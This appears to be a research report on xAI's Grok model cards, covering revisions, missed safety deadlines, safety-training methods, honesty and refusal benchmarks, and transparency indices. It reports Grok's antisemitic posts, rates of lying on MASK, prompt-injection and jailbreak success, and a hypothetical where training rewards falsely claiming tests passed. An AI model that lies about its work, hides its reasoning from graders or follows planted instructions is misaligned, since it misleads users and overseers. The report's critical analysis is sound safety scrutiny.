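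A model card may have gone online later than the date printed on it. In *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026), xAI announced the model on 12 August, the date on the model's card. A day later, Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported that the model had shipped without a card. Forkast's bylines suggest that software writes its articles, so Forkast may have missed the card, but xAI could also have posted the card some hours after the model.

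The evidence for two other entries is weaker. The release date for Grok Code Fast 1 comes from an unofficial list, systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)*. According to the same list, xAI redirected users of the original Grok 4 to Grok 4.3 on 15 May 2026, so Grok 4.3 was available by then.

It is unclear whether xAI published model cards for Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.7. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.3* page links to a "model card", but the link leads to Google's own model catalogue, where the term can mean little more than a product page. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that xAI claimed record scores for Grok 4.7 on tests of blocking malicious biology and cybersecurity requests. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI says it publishes "detailed model cards for each of our frontier models". It doesn't define a frontier model or set a deadline,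 so it could publish a card late, or perhaps not at all, without breaking this promise.

### Cards that changed after publication

xAI has changed at least three of its cards after publishing them. The first version of the Grok 4 card named the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in connection with outside tests of the model's hacking abilities. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, found that xAI removed the name on 21 or 22 August 2025. The company kept its claim about third-party testing and left the date on the card at 20 August. The post's author did not know the reason.

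xAI was more open about later revisions. It printed a second date on the revised Grok 4.5 card, but did not list the changes, some of which were large. On CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws, the original card showed 80.4% for Grok 4.5 and zero for Claude Opus 4.8, because Opus had refused the tasks. The revised card shows 78.1% for Opus 4.8, taken from Anthropic's own results, which cuts Grok's lead from about 80 points to about two.

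The revision also seems to have introduced a mistake. The reported scores of Grok 4.5 and Opus 4.8 on a search-based question-answering test fell from about 85% each to 38.4% and 40.7%, which are identical to their scores on an unrelated database test in the same card.

The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) includes a list of changes. Five days after the release, xAI corrected results on tests of cybersecurity requests, self-harm and honesty, among others. Safety scores quoted from the card before then may therefore be wrong, so it helps to give the revision date when citing a Grok card.

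### The missed deadline

xAI's first promises about safety documents concerned a framework, which sets out how a company will test for and limit severe risks across its models. In May 2024, xAI and other developers agreed to publish such frameworks by the next international AI summit, according to the text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That summit took place in France in February 2025.

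xAI met the date only with a draft. Its *RMF Draft* (2025) dates from 10 February, and a further draft followed ten days later. In the later draft, xAI (2025) planned an updated version "within three months". Many of the limits in it were placeholders, such as "X%" with an example beside it. The draft also applied only to future models "not currently in development", which ruled out Grok 3 and perhaps Grok 4 as well.

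Even if xAI had finished the framework on time, customers might not have got a model card. In the draft, xAI lists benchmark results among what it "may publish" and describes sharing them with "relevant audiences" when it releases a major model, which could have meant a public card or a private briefing for officials.

*xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* (Çelebi, 2025) reported on 14 May that xAI had missed its 10 May deadline, citing the watchdog group The Midas Project. Counting three months from the later draft would move the deadline to 20 May, but xAI missed that date too. It published the full framework on 20 August, 102 days after the earlier deadline. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher) calls the framework six months late, because the commitment made in Seoul was to publish by the February summit.

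### The dispute of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, Grok began posting antisemitic remarks on X and calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that the problem would be fixed. That evening he and his team presented Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration without mentioning the posts, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported.

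The posts came from an earlier version of Grok, so a card for Grok 4 might not have explained them, but they raised the question of how xAI trained and tested its models. xAI blamed the posts on instructions that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are "politically correct". Willison pointed out that those instructions were missing from the Grok system prompts xAI had already published. He also quoted a reader, Ian Bicking, who argued that a change of prompt could not make other companies' models behave this way. That is probably too sweeping, but if a few lines of instructions were enough to cause the posts, Grok's safety training must have done little to prevent them.

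Two researchers at rival companies then criticised xAI publicly. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, called its conduct "completely irresponsible". He wrote that Grok had no system card and gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, and that it was "unclear if any safety training was done". Al-Sibai's *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* also quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called it "reckless" to launch without any documentation of safety testing. Barak acknowledged that he worked for a competitor, but anyone could check their main complaint, that xAI had published no card for Grok 4.

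Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had done no such testing. He wrote that it had run "dangerous capability evals" but gave no results. Marks had also accused xAI of failing to document its findings, which Hendrycks did not dispute. He also did not address Barak's doubt about safety training, since a company can run capability tests on a model it has never trained to refuse anything.

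xAI could have ended much of the argument by releasing the results. But it did not respond when Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a system card existed or would be released. It was quicker to deal with Grok 4's behaviour. Users had found that the model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own, and within days xAI changed the system prompt and published the new wording.

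Other developers also released models without timely safety reports that year. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, apparently breaking promises made to the US government and at international summits. OpenAI had also released models before publishing their system cards. Marks conceded that both companies had "issues", but argued that they at least tested their models before release and documented what they found. Judged by published documents, this distinction was fair, because Google and OpenAI had been late with particular reports, while xAI had not published safety test results for any version of Grok.

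The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which xAI published in August, did not fully settle the dispute. It reports capability tests of the kind Hendrycks mentioned, but not when xAI ran them, so they neither confirm nor refute his claim about testing before the launch. Its refusal scores include the effect of safeguards that xAI had added to the model. According to the LessWrong post, Grok 4 had "no meaningful safety guardrails" when it came out, and xAI apparently added instructions against misuse to its system prompt in late August. The scores therefore describe the product after the dispute, and customers still can't tell how the July version would have done.

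### Did the criticism prompt the Grok 4 card?

xAI does not mention its critics in the Grok 4 card. It gives general reasons for publishing, such as helping developers coordinate on safety, helping governments pass sensible laws and keeping the public informed. These reasons applied just as well to Grok 3, which had no card, so they don't explain why xAI began publishing safety results in August 2025.

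The timing makes criticism a plausible cause. xAI had released Grok 4 without a card and in mid-July would not tell a reporter whether one existed. It published one about five weeks later. The card also addresses some of the complaints, since it lists the tests xAI ran, which Marks had wondered about, and describes filters for requests about chemical weapons, on which Barak had complained that Grok gave advice. But any reasonably complete safety document would have covered both subjects, and the timing alone does not show that criticism prompted the card.

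The overdue framework explains the card's publication at least as much as the dispute does. xAI (2025) dated its *Risk Management Framework* 20 August, the same day as the card, and the card presents its tests as a way of following the framework. Five of the card's benchmarks were already in the framework's February draft: three on biology and other weapons-related knowledge, one on hacking and one on honesty. xAI had therefore planned much of this testing five months before the dispute, and it might have published the results with the framework even without the dispute.

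New EU regulation may also have contributed. Duties for developers of general-purpose AI models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and xAI notes in the card that Grok 4 was available in the EU.

xAI had been slow to respond to public criticism before, taking another three months to publish the framework after reports in May that it had missed its deadline. The July criticism may have had more effect because it was louder and concerned a model that people were already using. Most likely, xAI always meant to publish some test results with its framework, and the dispute made it harder to delay them further or to leave out Grok 4. Only a statement from xAI or its internal records could confirm this.

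## What do the Grok model cards say about safety training?

xAI's fullest account of safety training is in the Grok 4.20 card from April 2026, and it takes up only a few short paragraphs. In its first card with safety tests, for Grok 4, the company gave most of the credit for Grok's good behaviour to a system prompt. For the two models after Grok 4.20, it covered safety training in one sentence.

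| Model | How xAI describes the safety training |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | A passing mention of "our safety training" |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | Safety training "to reduce the risks of misuse" |
| Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | Demonstrations of correct refusals |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Demonstrations of suitable responses to harmful and harmless requests; training for honesty and against sycophancy |
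| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | SFT on reasoning about the refusal policy; reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests; a penalty for behaviour such as deception |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 (July and August 2026) | One sentence that lists SFT and reinforcement learning |
| Grok 4.7 (September 2026, launch page) | "An entirely new safeguard stack", with no method |

### From a system prompt to trained refusals

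In the Grok 4 card, xAI says that earlier versions of Grok would help with serious crimes and were easy to hijack with planted instructions. Its main remedy was a system prompt with a basic refusal policy, which told Grok 4 to decline requests that showed clear intent to do severe, imminent harm to others. xAI found that the model then reasoned about the policy before answering and refused harmful requests far more often. xAI also added a warning about jailbreaks and an instruction to be honest, and reports that both worked.

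The card's paragraph on training lists SFT and reinforcement learning, with rewards from human feedback, grading by other models and "verifiable" results, such as whether code passes its tests. xAI doesn't say that any of this is used to train refusals. In July, Barak questioned whether Grok 4 had any safety training. xAI confirmed in August that it had some, but didn't describe it.

The next two cards add little. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) lists safety training among the safeguards, and the Grok 4 Fast card mentions demonstrations of refusals that follow xAI's default safety policy. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) is the first with a section on safety training. The training demonstrations covered harmless requests as well as harmful ones, which helps to limit over-refusal. xAI does not report how many demonstrations it used or who wrote them.

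The target also changed with Grok 4.1, which was to refuse requests with a clear intent to break the law, "without over-refusing sensitive or controversial queries". For example, someone who wants to grow a few cannabis plants where that is illegal clearly intends to break the law but poses little threat of severe harm to others. Grok 4's policy would probably allow the model to answer, while Grok 4.1's would not. xAI does not explain the change.

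### Deliberative alignment

xAI says it trained Grok 4.20 using SFT on "rollouts that reason about the refusal policy" (a rollout is one complete attempt by the model, usually including its reasoning). It calls this "similar in spirit" to deliberative alignment, a method that Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in *Deliberative Alignment* (2024).

1. The developer starts with a reasoning model that has learned to be helpful but has had no safety training.
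2. The developer gives this model a request along with the relevant part of a written safety policy, and asks it to reason about the policy before it answers. For the filing-cabinet break-in, the model might note the plan to steal documents, find the rule on theft and decide to refuse.
3. A second model, which can also see the policy, grades the attempts. The developer keeps the good ones.
4. The developer removes the policy from the prompts and runs SFT on the requests, the reasoning and the answers. The model now has to produce reasoning about a policy it can't see, so it has to learn what the policy contains.
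5. In reinforcement learning, the grader scores new answers against the policy without seeing the reasoning. If the grader rewarded the reasoning directly, the model might learn to write reasoning that looks good and hides what it is doing.

Step 4 is the main difference from the Grok 4 approach, which needed the policy in the prompt every time. Guan and colleagues also trained versions with safety data in SFT only, in reinforcement learning only, in both stages and in neither. The versions with safety data in only one stage had results between those of the other two. xAI cites the paper but reports no such comparison for Grok.

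### Safe-completion training

xAI also used techniques "similar to" safe-completion training for "certain domains", which it doesn't name. Yuan and colleagues developed this method for requests whose purpose is unclear. A locksmith and a burglar might both ask how people open office filing cabinets without a key, for instance. A model trained only to answer or refuse has to guess who is asking, and either guess can be wrong.

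Safe-completion training also begins with SFT on reasoning about a policy, but the policy covers what an answer may contain. The model can answer in full, give a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, or decline and suggest something safer. In reinforcement learning, graders then score each answer for helpfulness and for safety, and the reward is the product of the two scores:

$$\text{reward} = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

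The scores below are invented.

| Answer to the question about cabinets | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps for defeating a particular lock | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| A flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Why cheap locks fail, and how to get a locksmith or a replacement key | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

Because the scores are multiplied, a very unsafe answer earns little reward however useful it is, and so does a refusal that doesn't help the user. Microsoft AI's gate for MAI-Thinking-1 also prevents quality from making up for a lack of safety, but it cuts the reward to the minimum at a fixed threshold.

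### What does "similar in spirit" commit xAI to?

According to the Grok 4.20 model card, xAI trained the model with supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning about a refusal policy, then with reinforcement learning on harmful and harmless requests. xAI does not report whether it removed the policy from the prompts before fine-tuning, whether a grader filtered the examples, or whether the grader used in reinforcement learning could read the model's reasoning.

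If the policy stayed in the prompts during training, Grok 4.20 may still depend on having it there, and may refuse less reliably when a customer supplies a different system prompt. If the grader had access to the model's reasoning, xAI omitted a precaution that Guan and colleagues took.

It is also unclear how the two OpenAI methods fit together in Grok. xAI's refusal policy depends on the user's intent, while safe-completion training was designed to depend less on it. The question about filing cabinets shows no clear intent to break the law, so Grok should answer it under the refusal policy, but safe-completion training should make it leave out the most dangerous details whoever is asking. xAI may use the stricter approach for biological and chemical weapons, since it already filters requests about them, but this is a guess.

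The card has one sentence on data. xAI trained the model on a mix of synthetic data and data from its products, and had the model itself generate attacks. The earlier Grok 4.1 card uses nearly the same sentence to describe how xAI trained its input filters, so xAI may have extended the method from the filters to the model.

### The penalty for deception, and Grok 4.20's results

xAI also penalised behaviour such as deception when it trained Grok 4.20. A language model judged how severe the behaviour was, and xAI lowered the reward accordingly. It applied the penalty in exercises designed to provoke the behaviour and, more generally, across other kinds of training.

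xAI doesn't give the size of its penalty for dishonesty, which affects whether training favours honest answers. Suppose that Grok is fixing a program during training. One attempt earns 0.8 but falsely claims that every test passed, while another earns 0.6 and admits that one test failed. A penalty of 0.5 would lower the dishonest attempt's score to 0.3, below the honest one's, but a penalty of 0.1 would lower it only to 0.7, so training would still favour the lie.

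In ordinary chat, Grok 4.20 answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's test, and jailbreaks raised the rate to 2% at most. It did worse as an agent that could use tools and take actions. On AgentHarm, a set of openly malicious tasks, it complied with 30%, while Grok 4 and the version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering each complied with 14%. On AgentDojo, which hides hostile instructions in the material an agent reads, attacks succeeded 33% of the time, up from 2% for Grok 4 and 5% for the reasoning version of Grok 4.1.

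xAI nevertheless writes that its safety training can "greatly improve the adversarial robustness of our system", a sentence it copied from the Grok 4.1 card. That may be true in comparison with an untrained Grok 4.20, but the card has no scores for one.

xAI also ran an automated audit, in which another model built detailed scenarios to tempt Grok into misbehaving. The table gives the share of misuse scenarios in which Grok cooperated.

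| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 19% | 33% | 14% |
| Agent | 16% | 24% | 18% |
| With a system prompt that encourages misuse | 16% | 20% | 32% |

xAI attributes the 32% to the model's improved ability to follow system prompts. It suggests the same cause for Grok 4.20's better honesty score, although it had also trained the model against deception. If xAI is right on both counts, Grok 4.20 is more honest when its instructions call for honesty and more harmful when they call for harm. This is a serious weakness in a model for developers, who often write their own system prompts. It also suggests that training Grok to reason about the policy did not make its refusals independent of the prompt.

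### One sentence for Grok 4.5 and 4.6

In the Grok 4.5 card, xAI writes that it uses supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train the model to refuse requests that show clear intent to cause severe harm or commit crimes. The rewards come from human feedback, verifiable results and grading by models, the same three sources as in the Grok 4 card. The Grok 4.6 card repeats the sentence.

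Neither card mentions reasoning about the policy, safe completions or the penalty for deception, and neither refers readers to the Grok 4.20 card for the method. Grok 4.5 began a new family of models, so xAI may no longer use the method described in the older card.

xAI wrote more about how it taught Grok 4.6 to do useful work than about its safety training, so secrecy about training in general doesn't explain why the safety description is so short. Grok 4.5 produced many of the training examples for useful work, and other models screened out bad ones. xAI then used reinforcement learning on tasks that included office work, web development and computer-aided design. xAI states that the card's primary purpose is to describe the model's capabilities. Its *Trust & Safety* page lists capabilities, limitations, safety evaluations and intended use as the subjects of its model cards, but not training.

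xAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) promotes a new "safeguard stack". In the previous two cards, xAI's safeguards included training, system prompts and filters, so any of these could have changed. Grok 4.7 does use a new, larger base model, so xAI must at least have repeated whatever safety post-training it does. It reports that only 3.3% of risky requests got through on HackerBench, its own cybersecurity test, compared with 6.9% for Grok 4.6. But it had moved from version 0.2 of the test to version 0.3, so the figures may not be comparable.

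### Did honesty training make Grok 4.1 lie less?

xAI measures its dishonesty rates with MASK, a test that Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025). Their co-author Dan Hendrycks is the xAI adviser who defended the company's testing of Grok 4.

The test has 1,000 questions. In an invented example, the tester tells the model that it is a press officer for a well-known toy company, and a reporter asks whether the company has ever recalled a toy. The tester then asks about recalls in a separate conversation, without the pressure. If the model told the reporter no but consistently answers yes in the separate conversation, the test counts that as a lie. If its answers in the separate conversation are inconsistent, the test doesn't count a lie, because the model has no settled belief to contradict.

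In the Grok 4.1 model card, xAI reports that honesty training made the model lie less often, and it makes a similar claim about sycophancy. But Grok 4.1 scored worse than Grok 4 on both dishonesty and sycophancy.

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASK dishonesty rate | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Sycophancy | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |

The claim and the table can both be right, because the claim compares Grok 4.1 with the same model before honesty training, while the table compares it with Grok 4. If Grok 4.1 lied on 65% of the questions before the training and 49% after it, the training removed about a quarter of the lies but still left the model less honest than Grok 4. If the earlier rate was 50%, the training did almost nothing, though xAI's claim would still be true. The card doesn't give the rate from before the training, so readers can't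 tell how much the training helped.

With 1,000 questions, chance could easily explain a gap of three points between two models, but probably not a gap of six. The system prompt may also have contributed, since a line telling Grok 4 Fast to be honest cut the rate by more than half. Grok 4's score includes the effect of a similar instruction. xAI tested Grok 4.1 with the prompt it used in its products, but doesn't say whether that prompt had one.

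### Why scores from different cards don't line up

Grok's dishonesty rate appears to have fallen from 43% to under 2% in a year, but xAI changed the test along the way.

| Model | Version of MASK | Dishonesty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Original | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 | Original | 49% and 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | "Modified" | 27% |
| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90%, after a correction |

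xAI doesn't explain how it modified the test for Grok 4.20. It compares the new 27% with the 43% from the Grok 4 card, which used the original test, and concludes that Grok 4.20 is "significantly more honest". For Grok 4.5, xAI changed the grading so that a response no longer counts as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role and aware of doing so.

This change has a good reason behind it: a model that plays a part may not be lying, just as an actor who speaks false lines isn't. But assigning the model a role is one way to put it under pressure, so the new rule could exclude many of the cases the test was meant to catch. A customer who gets a false answer from a sales chatbot is misled even if the model is only playing a salesman. xAI could measure how much of the fall came from the new grading by regrading Grok 4.20's answers under the new rule, but it hasn't published such a figure.

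The Grok 4.6 rate is a corrected figure, and xAI doesn't give the original. Even after the correction, Grok 4.6 had nearly three times the dishonesty rate of Grok 4.5. If the new version of the test still has about 1,000 questions, the number of lies rose from about seven to about 19.

Refusal scores have similar problems. Grok 4's card reports that the model answered 0% of harmful requests in a test described as covering six languages. In the Grok 4.1 card, xAI admits that it had mistakenly used only the English prompts for earlier cards. Grok 4.1's rates of 7% and 5% cover all six languages, so it may have been no worse than Grok 4. Grok 4 may also have been less safe in Arabic or Japanese than its customers had reason to think.

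The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 answered 7% of plain harmful requests but, oddly, only 2% of those with a jailbreak added. This may be because xAI uses its jailbreak test to look for requests that the model "previously would have refused", which would exclude those it already answered. If so, the 2% includes only the additional failures that jailbreaks caused.

### The one-half rule and Grok Code Fast 1

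*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that xAI's August 2025 framework also used MASK as its criterion for deploying a model, requiring a dishonesty rate below 50%. xAI planned to add thresholds on other tests later.

A week after the framework came out, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programming. According to the LessWrong version of the same post, the model's card gave a MASK dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway, and did not directly acknowledge that it had broken its own rule. It considered the risk low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

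The post calls the limit of one half "comically bad" and the reasons "excuses". It says it is odd to exempt coding agents from a rule about loss of control. It also argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, so even a model that passed easily could be dangerous.

xAI's reasons have some force. A model that lies when it plays a press officer won't necessarily lie about code, and one with weaker abilities can do less damage. But in the same card xAI acknowledges that people could use the model for general chat through its API, and gives this as the reason for running most of the Grok 4 tests on it. Honesty also matters in coding, where an agent can claim to have fixed a fault that it never touched. xAI later built a test for this, FalseClaimBench, on which Grok 4.5 scored 84%.

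The criticism that MASK is the wrong test is stronger than the complaint about one release. If MASK scores reveal little about coding agents, xAI should have set a different limit for them before it had a failing score. A model could also easily meet or miss the limit by accident. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 passed by one point, or about ten questions out of 1,000, and a line in the system prompt can change the score by much more.

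xAI (2025) issued a later framework in December. By July 2026 the company was describing Grok 4.5's low MASK score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result", which suggests that a high score would no longer block a release by itself.

### The Grok cards on the checklist

| Item | Grok 4.20 card | Grok 4.6 card |
|---|---|---|
| Target behaviour | Refuse clear intent to break the law; answer sensitive or controversial questions | Refuse clear intent to cause severe harm or commit crimes |
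| Data | Synthetic and product data, harmful and harmless requests; no amounts | Nothing specific to safety |
| Method | SFT on policy reasoning, reinforcement learning and a penalty; no settings | SFT and reinforcement learning, with three sources of reward |
| Measured effect | None for training | None for training; scores with safeguards on |
| Known failures | Misuse encouraged by system prompts; weak results as an agent | Success rates for three groups of jailbreaks |
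| Model covered, with its date | The final version, apart from some outside tests of an early one | The final version, with a dated list of corrections |

xAI reports failures more openly than it describes training. In the Grok 4.6 card, for example, xAI shows that harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 1.5% for Grok 4.5 to 3.9%, even though its standard set of jailbreaks had almost stopped working. Over-refusal gets less attention. xAI has made avoiding it a goal since Grok 4.1, but the only rate of needless refusals in the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 is 0.0%, on the harmless tasks in its own cybersecurity test. Neither card has a matching figure for medicine, law or fiction.

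## How do the four compare with one another and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google?

Of the four, Microsoft has published the most detailed account of safety training and Mistral the least detailed. OpenAI and Anthropic are better than most of the four at reporting whether their safeguards work, but they can be just as vague about how they train their models. In a December 2025 rating, Amazon scored higher than both OpenAI and Anthropic for describing its stages of training.

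### The four on the checklist

The table rates each developer's fullest account of safety training and its account of its newest flagship. Mistral has one row because its announcements of Large 4 serve as both accounts. xAI's row for its newest flagship covers Grok 4.6 because it is unclear whether Grok 4.7 has a card. Amazon's row for its newest flagship covers Nova 2 and leaves out Ergo, the open-weight model from December 2026.

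"Specific" means an outsider could check the information or use it to predict how the model behaves. "Partial" means the developer covers the item only in general terms, or leaves out something that could change how readers interpret it. "None" means the developer discloses nothing about safety training under that heading. The ratings are judgements, and a stricter reader would lower some.

| | Target behaviour | Data | Method | Measured effect | Known failures | Model and date |
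|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Phi-3 safety paper (2024) | Partial | Specific | Specific | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Microsoft, MAI-Thinking-1 report (2026) | Partial | Partial | Specific | Partial | Specific | Specific |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 card (2026) | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Specific | Specific |
| xAI, Grok 4.6 card (2026) | Partial | None | Partial | None | Specific | Specific |
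| Amazon, first Nova report (2024) | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Partial | Partial |
| Amazon, Nova 2 report and service card (2025) | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | Specific |
| Mistral, Large 4 announcements (2026) | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | Partial | Specific |

No document rates better than "partial" on target behaviour, because none gives usable rules for borderline requests. None rates better than "partial" on measured effect either. Microsoft AI and Mistral compare one version of a model with the next, but the versions may differ in more than their safety training. The baseline in the Phi-3 paper is unclear.

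Microsoft, Amazon and xAI each have an older and a newer row. In the newer document, all three disclosed less about their safety data but were at least as clear about which model the document covers. Clearer labelling helps customers check whether a score applies to the version they use, but researchers have less information than before to explain why a model got that score.

Adding up the ratings would be misleading. The Grok 4.6 card and the Phi-3 paper each have two "specific" ratings, but xAI's are for reporting failures and identifying the version, while Microsoft's are for data and method, the items developers are most reluctant to disclose.

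### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on how much they disclose about their main model. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point, on subjects ranging from training data sources to whistleblower protection.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Two team members independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled disagreements by discussion. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by about ten points on average.

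The 2025 Index covers three of the four developers. Microsoft took part in 2024 but declined in 2025, so it has no current score, although it gives the fullest account of safety training. Some of the companies that declined said they were too busy, or that such transparency did not suit a business that sells to other businesses. Wan and colleagues do not say which company gave which reason.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest and is the one on the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). The table gives the totals and the results closest to the checklist.

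| | Total (of 100) | Data sources (of 12) | Behaviour policy (of 4) | Model safeguards (of 5) | Reports how well safeguards work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 4 | 3 | 2 | No |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | 39 | 2 | 3 | 3 | No |
| OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Yes |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 0 | No |

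Companies earn the behaviour policy points by disclosing what the model may and may not do, how it should respond, its system prompt and its intermediate reasoning. The last column shows one of the five indicators for model safeguards.

The average total was about 41. IBM got 95, and xAI tied with the image company Midjourney for the lowest total. IBM's score suggests that the others could disclose much more, although a company with more valuable secrets may have stronger reasons not to.

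### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose

These results provide a baseline for the three leading developers, although all three have since released newer flagship models. Each listed the safeguards it applied during post-training. OpenAI and Anthropic also linked those safeguards to particular risks and reported how well they worked, but Google did neither.

A developer earns the point for reporting how well safeguards work only if it publishes risk test results from before and after applying them. In the Index's hypothetical example, the success rate of misinformation attacks falls from 80% to 2%. Of the four, Microsoft came closest with Phi-3.5-Vision, publishing scores with and without safety post-training.

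OpenAI has disclosed more in separate research papers, such as those on deliberative alignment and safe-completion training, which isolate the effect of its safety training.

But OpenAI and Anthropic earned no points for describing their stages of training or the purpose of each stage. Wan and colleagues don't list these results by company, but other figures in the paper imply them. Anthropic got at most three points for everything that goes into building a model, including data, computing power and training methods, and it got three for data sources alone, so it got none for training. OpenAI scored on only two indicators that Anthropic missed, one on rewards for finding flaws and one on deleting users' data, so it can't have earned the training points either.

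Amazon earned both by listing much the same stages as in its first Nova report and stating the purpose of each in one sentence. The standard is low, but OpenAI and Anthropic did not meet it with the models the Index scored.

The three also disclosed little about their data. Google scored highest, with four of the 12 points for data sources, but none of the three disclosed the size of its training data or the mix of languages and subjects in it. Anthropic called the missing information proprietary on 27 of the 100 indicators. Google acknowledged not disclosing the information on 30, and sometimes gave a more specific reason, such as the risk that attackers would poison its training data or that competitors would reverse-engineer its models.

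xAI and Mistral stand out from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google more for how little they disclosed about safeguards than for their silence on training methods. Amazon is closer to Google, since both named their safeguards but published no evidence of how well they worked.

### What the totals hide

A higher total does not always mean fuller disclosure about safety. Google and Amazon both rank above OpenAI, yet only OpenAI reported how well its safeguards worked.

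The points for model safeguards also cover more than safety training. Stanford CRFM gave Amazon the point for a list of "post-training mitigations" that included runtime filters and watermarks as well as SFT and RLHF. The "yes" for OpenAI and Anthropic in the last column could therefore refer partly to filters. Mistral's only point in this group was for protecting its model's weights from theft, which doesn't affect how the model behaves.

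On four of the five indicators, a company can earn the point by reporting that it does not reduce risk in the way the indicator describes. Mistral had described its open models as "not tuned for safety", but that description did not cover Medium 3, the closed model that the Index scored. If Mistral had said the same about Medium 3, it might have gained several points without making the model any safer.

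Mistral did much better on a separate group of indicators for safeguards that deployers can use, scoring four points out of five. This fits its policy of leaving most safety decisions to deployers. In its report on Mistral, Stanford CRFM gave the company's moderation service no credit under model safeguards, because the service is not part of the model's post-training.

xAI's total is out of date. The Index scored companies on their flagship as of May 2025, which for xAI was Grok 3, and that model had no card with safety tests. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* found refusal training only in xAI's draft risk framework, as an example of what the company might do for future models, and gave no points for it. On the strength of the Grok 4.20 card, xAI would probably now get a point for listing its safeguards, but still none for reporting their effect.

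### Who writes the report, and which indicators count

Amazon, Google and OpenAI wrote their own reports for the Index, while the Index team wrote those for Anthropic, Mistral and xAI from public information. On average, the team's reports scored about half as high as the companies' own, partly because a company can disclose new information in its report. Amazon, for example, told the Index that it trained its separate reward model for responsible AI on internally annotated data, a detail missing from the safety section of its first Nova report.

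The companies that declined to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators based on public material, such as open weights or terms of use, which the team should have been able to find for itself. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. This gap is much narrower than the gap in total scores, so some of the low scores for xAI and Mistral probably reflect their decision not to take part.

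The team could also miss public information. It ran an AI agent on the six companies that had not submitted reports, and the agent found relevant material that the human researchers had overlooked on eight to 17 indicators per company. The team checked these findings and added the relevant ones before scoring, but both searches may have missed other documents.

Comparisons between years are even less reliable. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the 2024 and 2025 editions, and 55 were new. Several of the others became stricter, because companies had been getting points for statements too vague to be useful. The average score fell from 58 to about 41, partly because of the stricter criteria and the addition of new companies.

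Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, the largest drop of any company. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and the Index assessed a closed model instead of one of its open-weights models. Mistral also lost all 15 of its points for data, computing power and other inputs, so it probably did become more secretive about its flagship. The drop doesn't show whether, or how much, its disclosures about safety training changed.

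### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates how responsibly companies develop AI, and disclosure is only one part of the rating. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index's summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, including xAI and Mistral but not Amazon or Microsoft. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators.

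| | Overall | Information sharing | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | C | C+ |
| xAI | F | D | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | F |

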